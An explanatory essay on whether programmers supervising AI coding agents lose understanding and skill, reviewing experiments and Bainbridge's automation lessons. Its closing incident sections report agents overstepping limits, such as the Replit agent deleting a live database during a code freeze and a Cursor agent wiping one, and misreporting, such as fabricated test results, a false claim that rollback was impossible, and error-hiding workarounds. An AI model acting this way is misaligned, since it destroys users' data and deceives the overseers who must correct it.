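| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood generated code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. Measured by time per fault, generated code had over four-fifths of the advantage that their own code had over a stranger's. Some of that advantage may come from having worked on the problem and tested the solution, which they had not done for the unfamiliar code. They also had to find five faults in the unfamiliar method but only four in each of the others.

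Using the AI saved people an average of about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the time they spent looking for faults. But they also missed more faults, about one extra for every three people. Oertel and colleagues therefore suggest that cognitive debt may lower the quality of programmers' work as well as take up their time.

Memory explains part of the advantage participants had with their own code. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own method, but for only 34% of those in the generated one. The test therefore differs somewhat from a real repair. The researchers planted the faults after participants had finished, so anyone who remembered the original could spot the change. A programmer who takes over from an agent is often looking for a mistake that was there from the start, which remembering the code will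 not reveal.

Participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the AI's code in their solutions took longer to find faults. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. "Tests pass, zap, done," one said. "That's a problem for my future self." Six described loops in which they pasted an error message into the AI and received new code that also failed. They ended up with neither a working program nor a better understanding of the problem, which is a bad position from which to take over the code.

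Storey worries that teams do not realise how much understanding they have lost. Individuals, however, seem to judge their own understanding reasonably well when asked. In experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, people who said they understood their code better generally did. By contrast, some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' planted-defect experiment were confident that faulty code was correct. It may be easier for people to judge how well they understand a program than whether it has a bug.

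### What students remembered after two days

Bergh and Vassar tested how much first-year students remembered of three short programs in C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 had used ChatGPT and 26 ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the programming tasks and the others 69%. On a ten-question memory test immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%.

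In one question, Bergh and Vassar asked students to recall a line of code from their own solution. Immediately after the session, 24% of the ChatGPT users and 4% of the others could not recall any. After 48 hours, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users (41%) and one of the 26 others (4%) could not. The researchers did not run a statistical test on this question.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they forgot on the memory test as a whole. The gap already existed at the end of the session, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less during it. They also spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the other group. Less exposure to the code may explain some of the gap, though saving time is a large part of why people use AI.

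A programmer who cannot recall any of the code can still open the file and read it. The result is more relevant when a programmer gets a call about a failing system and has to decide which file to open first.

### Would professionals do better?

Most of the people in these experiments were students who worked on tiny programs for a session or two. A professional who has worked on a system for years already understands it, and may only need to learn the agent's latest change. Professionals also know they will be responsible for the code, whereas only 16% of the students in Balepur's experiment had expected to extend or modify their game. This difference in expectations could matter a lot. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test, but hardly any worse if they knew the test was coming.

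Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem. The AI systems were old or weak by the standards of late 2026, so people had to stay involved. Oertel's participants used a small model that never solved one of the three tasks on its first attempt when given only the description, and they had to copy its code into the project themselves. Balepur's agent users averaged almost six prompts to produce a game with about 125 lines of JavaScript. A supervisor whose agent works alone for hours may send fewer prompts for a change many times as long, and so have less chance to learn how the code works.

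### Rebuilding the picture by reading

A supervisor who doesn't know the code may be able to learn it when necessary. The best indication of how long this takes comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with AI assistants. Other developers, who had never seen the application, then extended that work without AI.

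The newcomers took a median of 136 minutes if the earlier developer had used AI and 173 minutes if not. Neither this difference nor the difference in the quality of the finished code was statistically significant, so AI-assisted code was not detectably harder for a newcomer to take over than code written without AI. If supervisors struggle with an agent's code, it may be because they are unfamiliar with it rather than because the code is especially hard to understand.

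The experiment also counts against the strict version of Naur's claim, since 75 newcomers extended a program without talking to its author. Their changes were small, typically 50 to 80 added lines, and took two or three hours, including setup, reading, writing and testing. Only a third of the developers assigned to this part submitted a valid solution, so these times may leave out those who would have struggled most. Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, when programmers mostly used AI for completion and chat, so it is unclear whether code from today's agents would be as easy to take over.

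Programmers can also keep their understanding of the code up to date as they work. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding of the application, even though they had already spent up to half an hour in the same code without it. After writing code, the students with better understanding went back to inspect code 4.7 times as often as the others. Inspecting it may have helped them, or better programmers may be more likely to do it.

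Some code needs less attention. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that if a feature just fetches data and displays it in a standard format, it is enough to try the feature, guess how it works and glance at the code to confirm the guess. He worries about the core of an application, because if programmers don't understand how that works, planning new features gets harder and work eventually slows down.

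### Asking the agent to explain

Asking the agent about the code might be quicker than reading it, but none of these experiments measured how long it takes to regain an understanding of the code that way. Six of the students in Balepur's experiment asked the agent to explain their code while they were building the game. They averaged 64% on the questions about it, slightly less than the students who copied the task's requirements into their prompts. This is weak evidence about whether explanations help, since the group was very small and people may ask for an explanation because they are already lost.

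Storey warns against letting AI write the explanations as well as the code, because the documentation can then make a team seem to understand the code when nobody has learned anything. That is a fair warning about explanations nobody reads closely, but a programmer with a specific question can check the answer against the code more easily than they could check a long general summary.

In the online shop from the previous section, a programmer who took over the delivery code could ask an agent what `subtotal` means. The agent could search every place that uses it and report that it is the price before discounts. This might take a minute, and the programmer could confirm the answer with a test order. Naur's second team, without such help, had to know which part of the documentation to look for, and they overlooked features that it described at length.

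The agent could not tell from the code alone whether the shop wanted the $50 minimum to apply before or after discounts. Whoever asked for the feature had already decided this. Storey calls missing records of goals, limits and reasons *intent debt*, and points out that such records are easiest to write when the decision is made and sometimes impossible to recover later. Here the agent's original plan stated the rule correctly, so a programmer who still had the plan would see at once that the code was wrong. Without it, they would have to find the person who asked for free delivery.

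## Do programmers who use agents lose skill or fail to build it?

A good programmer can learn enough about an unfamiliar codebase to change it within a few hours, as the newcomers in Borg and colleagues' experiment did. Learning to program well takes years, so a decline in skill would be much harder to repair than a gap in knowledge of one program. Using agents might make experienced programmers worse or keep learners from becoming good. Researchers have run several experiments on learning, but almost none on whether experienced programmers lose skill.

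### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library (ready-made code that other programs can use). Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as keeping a clock running while it waits for data. All the participants had used Python at least once a week for more than a year, and none had used Trio.

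The researchers randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone received written instructions and could search the web. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Participants had up to 35 minutes, then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

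Shen and Tamkin report that the AI users scored 17% lower. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, so the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4 percentage points, so the exact size is slightly unclear. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.74, which means that if scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI did better than the average AI user.

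The AI users gained little in return. They averaged about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. All the AI users finished both tasks. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second, but as a group they still learned more.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Both groups had read plenty of code, but the median participant hit three errors without AI and only one with it. Some of these errors were typing mistakes, while others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several functions at once, which the quiz also covered. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by fixing their own errors. This is plausible, but they had not planned to compare question types, and each type had only a few questions. If the result holds up, it is bad news for supervisors, who need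 to find faults more than write code.

People at every level of experience scored lower on average with AI. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 said they had been coding for at least seven years. Experienced programmers can therefore fail to build skill too. They have to keep learning because libraries and languages keep changing, and if they leave each new library to an agent, they can fall behind without forgetting anything.

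### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then let it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
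| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 33%. The 12 in the bottom half averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. Those who asked only about concepts were also a little quicker than the group without AI, so the assistant seems to have helped them without reducing how much they learned.

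However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups were tiny. Programmers who ask about concepts may already be more curious or more able. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were both the slowest and the lowest-scoring, as one would expect if they had been struggling from the start. Still, one comparison suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it. Some participants retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, which took longer, but they did no better on the quiz.

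### Would the gap be larger with an agent?

Participants used a chat assistant, so they had to work out what to ask and put the answers into their own code. A coding agent would have done most of that work and prevented most of the errors that seemed to help people learn Trio. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect their result to be a lower bound. In support of this, Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood their code less well than chatbot users did.

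Other features of the experiment may have made the gap larger than it would be at work. Participants received a flat fee of $150, were told to work as fast as possible, and would probably never need Trio again. They knew a quiz was coming, but a programmer who must maintain the code for years has a better reason to understand it.

The design also excluded one way AI might help people learn. Shen and Tamkin cut the number of tasks from five to two, partly because AI users were likely to finish more tasks and so meet more of Trio's concepts. This made it fairer to compare what people learned from the same task. But a programmer whose agent halves the time each task takes might work with twice as many libraries in a year, learning less about each but something about more of them. The "lower bound" applies to learning per task, and nobody has measured how much programmers learn over a year.

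Participants also took the quiz within about an hour of starting. Bergh and Vassar found that a similar gap among students remained after two days, but even a lasting gap in knowledge of one library is much narrower than an inability to program.

### AI can also teach

Experiments outside programming suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on what it does for the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several, including a study by Bastani and colleagues of about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, and the researchers detected no harm to exam scores. They assigned the two versions at random, so the difference can't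 be due to keener students choosing hints.

In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. As in the Trio experiment, people who asked for explanations did best, but in both experiments they chose to ask rather than being assigned to.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers the longest period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of possible AI use in their practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users whose records showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating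 points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

There was no significant association among users who had reached two international competitions that ban AI, including in their qualifying rounds. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice, leaving those who use it to support their practice.

The explanation fits the experiments, but the measure of AI use is indirect. A careful programmer who thinks before submitting would leave much the same record as one who uses AI. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests, so some of the ratings may reflect skill with AI. A 6% smaller gain also means that people still improved, but slightly more slowly.

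### Do experienced programmers get worse?

No known study has measured how well experienced programmers code without AI before and after months of using agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* describes the evidence on skill loss in software engineering as industry usage data and self-reports, with "causal evidence pending". News coverage is often less careful. For example, Lenharo's article says evidence suggests that "deskilling" is starting in computer science. The Trio experiment doesn't show deskilling, because its participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose.

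For programmers, the evidence for Bainbridge's premise about skill loss therefore consists of surveys, personal accounts and the comparison with pilots and doctors. The comparison with doctors is weaker than it first appears. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the colonoscopy study covered only 19 specialists, and that two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

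The study of working programmers that comes closest to answering this question measured their work but not their unaided ability. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared the work of 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents, with 228 developers from projects without agents as a comparison group. The developers put as much effort into coding as before and did slightly more testing, and their descriptions of changes became 77% longer. Their reviews became quicker, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in the comparison group.

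Awan concludes that developers show no sign of making less productive effort. This is evidence against the idea that agents make people careless, but it is weak evidence about skill. An agent can write both tests and descriptions, so some of the improvement may be the agent's work, and a programmer's output could improve for years while their own ability declined.

Experienced people in other occupations have sometimes learned from AI. Yao cites a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers, some of whom drafted with AI. In a later task without it, the senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the comparison group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it, though some of that improvement may come from experience. In both jobs, people kept doing the work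 themselves, with suggestions from the AI. A supervisor whose agent returns a finished change gets less of this practice.

Some programmers say they are losing skill. In the personal essay *Stack Underflow*, software engineer Malouf (2026) asks, "how can I manage what I'm forgetting how to do myself?" One person's testimony shows that the worry exists among people who do the job, but not how much they have forgotten or whether a week of practice would bring it back.

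### Decline that people don't notice

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that experts who use AI may not realise they are losing skill. Someone who gives up a task knows they are out of practice, but someone who keeps doing it with AI still sees good results and may not notice that the AI now does the parts that need most thought. Their example is a surgeon who believes their skills are sharp because their operations go well, and doesn't consider how they would manage without the AI's guidance.

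Similarly, a record of accepting forty good changes a month doesn't show whether a programmer could have written any of them, and the programmer may have no reason to find out until an agent fails.

Macnamara and colleagues also expect AI to make skills decline faster than older automation did, because it takes over more of the thinking, and thinking skills tend to fade first. The argument is reasonable but theoretical. They reported no measurements of their own and knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

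Later experiments support part of it. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, people who had asked for AI help then solved 3.42 puzzles per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Their scores with AI poorly predicted how they would do alone. But weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, and the poor prediction doesn't show that people misjudged their own ability.

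Learners seem to have some idea of what they are missing. In the Trio experiment, the AI users reported learning less than the others did, and some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. A gradual decline in skill over two years is presumably harder to notice than having learned little in the last hour. Gillen's pilots, who overrated their manual flying, are a better guide to that kind of decline.

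### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice asked experienced programmers to do some of their normal work without AI. It wanted to measure productivity, but the second trial unintentionally tested how willing they were to work without AI.

The first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. AI increased the time by 19%, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had reduced it by 20%.

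The slowdown result is dated, since it concerns the tools of early 2025. The developers' mistaken estimates of their own speed matter more here. If experienced developers cannot tell whether AI has made them faster or slower, their impressions of whether it has made them less skilled may also be unreliable, whether or not they report a loss.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR considers both unreliable because too many developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks they were supposed to do by hand.

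This could mean that developers can no longer do the work unaided, or only that they prefer not to. METR mainly attributes it to the developers' expectation that AI would save them time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made slow work less attractive. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Even someone who could do those tasks unaided would rather not spend the extra 18 hours. Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If the comparison holds, developers can usually still work without AI, although they may be less skilled than they were.

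In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these numbers are too high, but people who believe them have an obvious reason to refuse to work without AI. The refusals are therefore evidence of preference and don't show that anyone has lost skill. A strong enough preference could still lead to skill loss, because people who never work unaided get no practice.

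Skill loss would also distort trials like these. Becker and colleagues calculate the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saves time. Suppose that a task takes a developer 60 minutes with or without AI, which makes S zero. If the developer gets rusty and now needs 75 minutes without AI, S becomes −20%, although the AI is no better than before. Better tools are the likelier explanation for most of the change between METR's two trials. But anyone who uses such figures to track AI's progress is assuming that people's unaided ability has stayed the same.

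### A study that would settle it

Fan proposes measuring people's ability without AI at the start (K₀) and again after a period of use (K₁). The change, K₁ − K₀, is what the existing studies of experienced programmers lack. A comparison group is also necessary, because people improve at a test when they take it twice and gain experience in the meantime. The effect of using agents would then be

(K₁ − K₀ for people who use agents freely) − (K₁ − K₀ for people who do a fixed share of their work without AI)

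A good test would cover what a supervisor might have to do when an agent fails, such as finding a fault in an unfamiliar program, repairing it by hand and judging whether a design will work. Researchers would assign participants to the groups at random and repeat the test after six months and a year. Beforehand, they would ask participants to predict their scores, which would show whether people notice a decline. Anyone whose score fell could then work without AI for two weeks and take another version of the test, and a quick recovery would mean they were only out of practice.

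The study would have to be much larger than METR's trials. Detecting a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% probability requires about 175 people in each group, or about 63 if people's first scores predict their later ones well (a correlation of 0.8).

It would be hard to get people to follow the rules. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and METR's developers were reluctant to work without it even when paid. Most experienced programmers have probably also used AI already, so their first score would not show how good they were before they started using it. Researchers could instead ask some of them to work without agents for several months. If those people improved more than colleagues who kept using agents, that would be good evidence that agents had been reducing their skill.

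### Where will the next supervisors come from?

Today's senior programmers learned to program before agents existed, so the software industry may face the problem Bainbridge foresaw for the next generation of plant operators. Companies could end up with too few successors because they hire fewer beginners, or with less capable ones because the beginners they hire get less practice.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of US payroll records up to September 2025 by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by about 20% from its peak in late 2022. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers of that age fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Fan cites another study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, that found declines in junior hiring at companies that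 had adopted AI.

AI isn't the only possible cause of the decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, while rising interest rates made growth more expensive to finance. The decline also began in late 2022, when AI coding tools could do little more than complete a few lines, so AI is a more convincing explanation for the later part of the fall. Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI removes some of the influence of the wider economy, but companies that are short of money may stop hiring beginners first whether or not they use AI.

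The payroll records end before agents became as capable as they are now, so they cannot show how agents have affected hiring since. *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026) reports a study in which junior workers feared for their long-term careers, but their fears are not evidence of how many jobs there are.

Even if companies know that they will need skilled people later, they may not pay to train them. *Managing the Human Fallback (2026)* uses a two-period model in which a company decides how much of a task to leave to a worker who is slower or less accurate than its AI. Letting the worker do more reduces output now but builds skill that the company may need when the AI fails. The worker can take that skill to another employer, so each company might prefer to hire seniors trained elsewhere, but they cannot all do this. However, workers value jobs that build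 their skill, so a company that cuts training may find it harder to attract them.

Trainees can have jobs and still get little practice, as happened in surgery. Yao describes a 2019 study by Beane of hospitals that adopted surgical robots. The expert surgeon at the console could control the whole procedure and needed less help, so trainees had less to do and the approved way of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn, and a junior programmer whose team gives the simple tasks to agents may have to do the same.

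In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied how beginners cope with agents. Five senior engineers first described problems that had taught them something hard to put into words, and together chose a debugging task based on one of those problems. Ten junior engineers, aged 22 to 24 and with no more than a year of full-time experience, then had 30 minutes to work on the task with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers had hidden the error messages, because serious faults in real software often produce no warning. Five other senior engineers reviewed the juniors' work, including their prompts, without knowing whose it was.

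On familiar work, juniors and seniors both gave the AI small, specific tasks. On unfamiliar work, the juniors tended either to rely on the agent too much or to avoid it, and they had little intuition to help them correct its mistakes. The seniors used it for ideas or low-level chores, and drew on instincts they had developed before AI. People in both groups said they worried about losing skill, and the juniors described feeling like impostors who had accomplished little themselves.

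The study describes the problem vividly but can't show that AI causes it. Beginners had poor intuition about unfamiliar faults long before agents existed, and the study had no comparison group of juniors who had learned without AI. Only the juniors did the debugging task, so the contrast with seniors comes largely from interviews. The researchers also recruited their 20 participants through LinkedIn and personal referrals.

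Other evidence suggests that the next generation of programmers may vary more in skill rather than all be worse. Among the patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' experiment, juniors who had used AI did no better or worse on average in a later task without it, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The Trio experiment had a similar split between people who asked questions and people who delegated. If this happens in software too, companies will still find good supervisors, but they won't be able to identify them from a record of successful work with agents.

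It will take several years to find out. Feng and colleagues counted engineers as senior only if they had worked full-time for at least five years. People who started work just after ChatGPT's release will reach five years at the end of 2027, and those who started when coding agents came into wide use in 2025 will reach it around 2030.

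## How does supervising code differ from flying a plane or running a plant?

Supervisors who have lost a skill, or never learned it, can sometimes make up for it by taking longer. A programmer who has forgotten how a library works can look it up, but a pilot whose aircraft is stalling doesn't have time to look anything up. Whether rusty programmers are as badly off as rusty pilots therefore depends on how quickly they have to act and how much of the damage they can undo.

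### Speed of failure and cost of stopping

Bainbridge did not recommend the same remedy for every automated process. She thought the choice depended, among other things, on how fast and how often the process or its controls fail, and on how simple and cheap it is to shut down. Her advice comes down to four rules:

- If stopping is simple and cheap, the automatic system should stop by itself.
- If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening before acting.
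- If there is less time than that, operators need responses they have practised until they hardly have to think, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.
- If failure takes only a few seconds, the response must be automatic. Where that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

An operator's own skill therefore matters most when stopping would do serious harm and time is short. An airliner in flight meets both conditions, and Air France 447 hit the sea less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected. Most software meets neither while programmers are still working on it but can meet both once people depend on it, so the table gives software two columns.

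| | Aircraft | Process plant | Code before release | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at take-over | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours, depending on the process | Hours or days | Often minutes, with losses mounting |
| Can the work stop safely? | Not in flight | Sometimes, often at a high cost | Yes | Stopping is itself an outage |
| Can people undo an action? | Only if there is time and height to spare | Not once a batch has spoiled | Nearly always | Code yes; data, payments and messages often not |
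| How failures show themselves | Warnings and instruments, which can mislead | Alarms, though a controller can hide a slow drift | Failed tests, or no sign at all | Alarms, complaints, or no sign for months |
| Automation's behaviour | Stable until engineers change it | Stable until engineers change it | Varies with model, prompt and codebase | Varies with model, prompt and codebase |
| Skill needed | Hand control, navigation, diagnosis | Well-judged adjustments, diagnosis | Reading code, thinking of test cases, judging designs | Fast diagnosis, knowing how to restore the system |

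### Why most coding escapes the trap

When a programmer finds the free-delivery bug in the online shop before release, nothing gets worse while they think about it. They can stop the agent, read the surrounding code, ask a colleague and come back the next day. Under Bainbridge's first rule, a stuck agent should stop, so nobody has to take over in a hurry.

Programmers can also return to an earlier version of their work, whereas a pilot who has descended too early can't go back to the plane's position of ten minutes ago and try again. Nearly all professional teams use version control, which stores a snapshot of the code each time somebody records a change. If an agent's third attempt is worse than its first, the programmer can restore the first with a single command.

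Returning to earlier versions also helps with diagnosis. Unlike a plant operator whose output has started to swing, a programmer can remove the last change, rerun the tests and see whether the fault disappears. If the fault entered somewhere in the last 1,000 changes, the programmer can test the version halfway through. If the fault is there, it entered in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Repeating this halves the number of possible changes each time, so finding the one that introduced the fault takes about ten tests (log₂ 1,000). The method needs a test that reliably reveals the fault, but it works even if the programmer knows very little about the code.

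This makes working storage much less important. A plant operator has no time to catch up in an emergency, but most employers can let a programmer spend a few hours on unfamiliar code now and then, as Borg's newcomers did.

But extra time helps a slow programmer more than one who doesn't know what to look for. A programmer who never thinks of testing an order with a discount could have all week and still miss the bug. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment faced no emergency and still missed most of the silent defects. Employers who expect changes at an agent's speed can also take that time away, as Friedrichsen pointed out.

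### When a live service fails

The comparison with a plant is much closer for people who keep services running. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that the work consists of taking control actions to keep a system healthy. Giving this work to agents is therefore control-system automation, which is what Bainbridge wrote about.

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a developer on the team that runs Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, describes how little time there can be. An alarm goes off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because an AI model's responses are stalling partway through. An agent searches the records and has a diagnosis ready 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call reads the agent's brief and replies with one sentence choosing what to do.

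Thirteen minutes is a long time for a pilot, and it falls under Bainbridge's rule for processes that can wait while somebody thinks. But customers are losing service during those minutes, and an engineer who was asleep at 2:32 has no current picture of the system. The agent's brief provides one, if the brief is correct. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs but weaker at telling causes from correlations. That would leave the engineer with the hardest part of the diagnosis, which is also the part Casner's pilots struggled with.

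Some of these emergencies are easy to resolve. If a service fails just after a new release, the team can restore the previous version without understanding the fault, and can automate that step. Skill matters more when the cause is old, unclear or outside the team's own code.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Version control can restore files, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or make an exposed password secret again. Database backups have limits too, because restoring Tuesday's copy on Thursday removes the orders that customers placed on Wednesday.

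Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's actions only read information, and calls these actions safe and reversible. That is mostly true, but if an agent reads a customer's medical record or a secret key and sends it to an outside service, the disclosure can't be undone, even though no files changed.

Agents can also do permanent damage too quickly for anyone to intervene. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that a Cursor agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April. Even an alert expert watching it would have had trouble stopping it. Under Bainbridge's rule for the fastest failures, protection has to be automatic, such as denying the agent permission to delete live data.

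### Faults that stay hidden

Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a failure by correcting for a growing fault, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously." Coding agents often don't fail obviously. An agent that hits an error may add a workaround that removes the error message, and the tests then pass.

Faulty code can go unnoticed for a long time, no matter who or what wrote it. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 service. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. It ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred, and on November 13 Outlook was down for most of the day. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing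 to do with the outage, so the case is evidence about software in general. But when agents write the code, the person who has to diagnose a months-old fault may never have understood that code.

The effect of a supervisor's skill depends on where the time goes. Roughly,

damage = r × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to repair)

where r is the loss per hour or day. Suppose that the delivery bug affects 20 orders a day and costs the shop $6 on each, or $120 a day. If nobody notices for 90 days, it costs $10,800. A skilled programmer might then diagnose and repair it in one hour and a rusty one in three, but the extra two hours cost only $10. Now suppose instead that the whole shop goes down and loses $2,000 an hour. An alarm sounds within a minute, and the same two hours cost $4,000. Better checking would prevent most of the loss from the hidden bug, while practice at diagnosis matters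 more in the outage.

### An assistant that keeps changing

A pilot can learn over several years what a particular autopilot does badly, because it follows rules that stay the same until engineers change them. A coding agent's work depends on the model, the instructions and the codebase, and two runs with the same prompt can produce different code. The supplier may also replace the model several times a year, so a programmer who trusts an agent because its last 500 changes were good may be relying on the record of a model that is no longer in use.

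Model upgrades could keep supervisors alert, as changing reliability did in Parasuraman's flight simulator, but their effects can be much harder to notice. The simulator's computer became much better or much worse every ten minutes, while a new model may be better overall but worse at one kind of task. Supervisors may even relax after an upgrade because they expect the new version to be better.

### What the outage surveys can't show

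*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused them outages. The figure doesn't show that agents make software less reliable, because organisations also had outages when people wrote all the code. Once agents write most of the code, most bugs will be in what they wrote, even if they make fewer mistakes than people do.

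InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports a survey that found the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to understanding and debugging it. This fits the experiments on comprehension, but Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools.

People can also be too quick to blame AI. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that ordinary automation caused a large failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025. Two automatic processes interfered with each other and erased the address of a database service. The published cause did not involve AI-written code.

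Individual incidents are weak evidence of how often agents cause trouble, but they can show whether a more skilled person would have made a difference. The clearest of the best-documented cases is the deletion of a database at Replit, a company that lets people build and run programs on its website.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, the agent deleted the live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. It also reportedly fabricated test results and data, which can hide failures in a way that no plant controller could.

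Lemkin publicised the loss on July 18. When he asked the agent about a rollback, which restores an earlier version, it replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked anyway, Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. That post is also dated July 18, so recovery probably took hours rather than days, though the false answer delayed it.

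A lack of knowledge did play a part here. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide clearly described the rollback feature, including for databases, and that Lemkin seemed to have believed the agent. Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the incident, more generously credits him with going against the agent's advice. Either way, someone who knew the product would have tried the rollback immediately. This looks more like a skill Lemkin never learned than one he had lost, and ten minutes with the guide would have taught it to him.

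Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation and the planning mode protect the database even if the user knows nothing about backups.

### Amazon, December 2025 and early 2026

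In December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending failed in one region. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours, a figure Reuters repeated.

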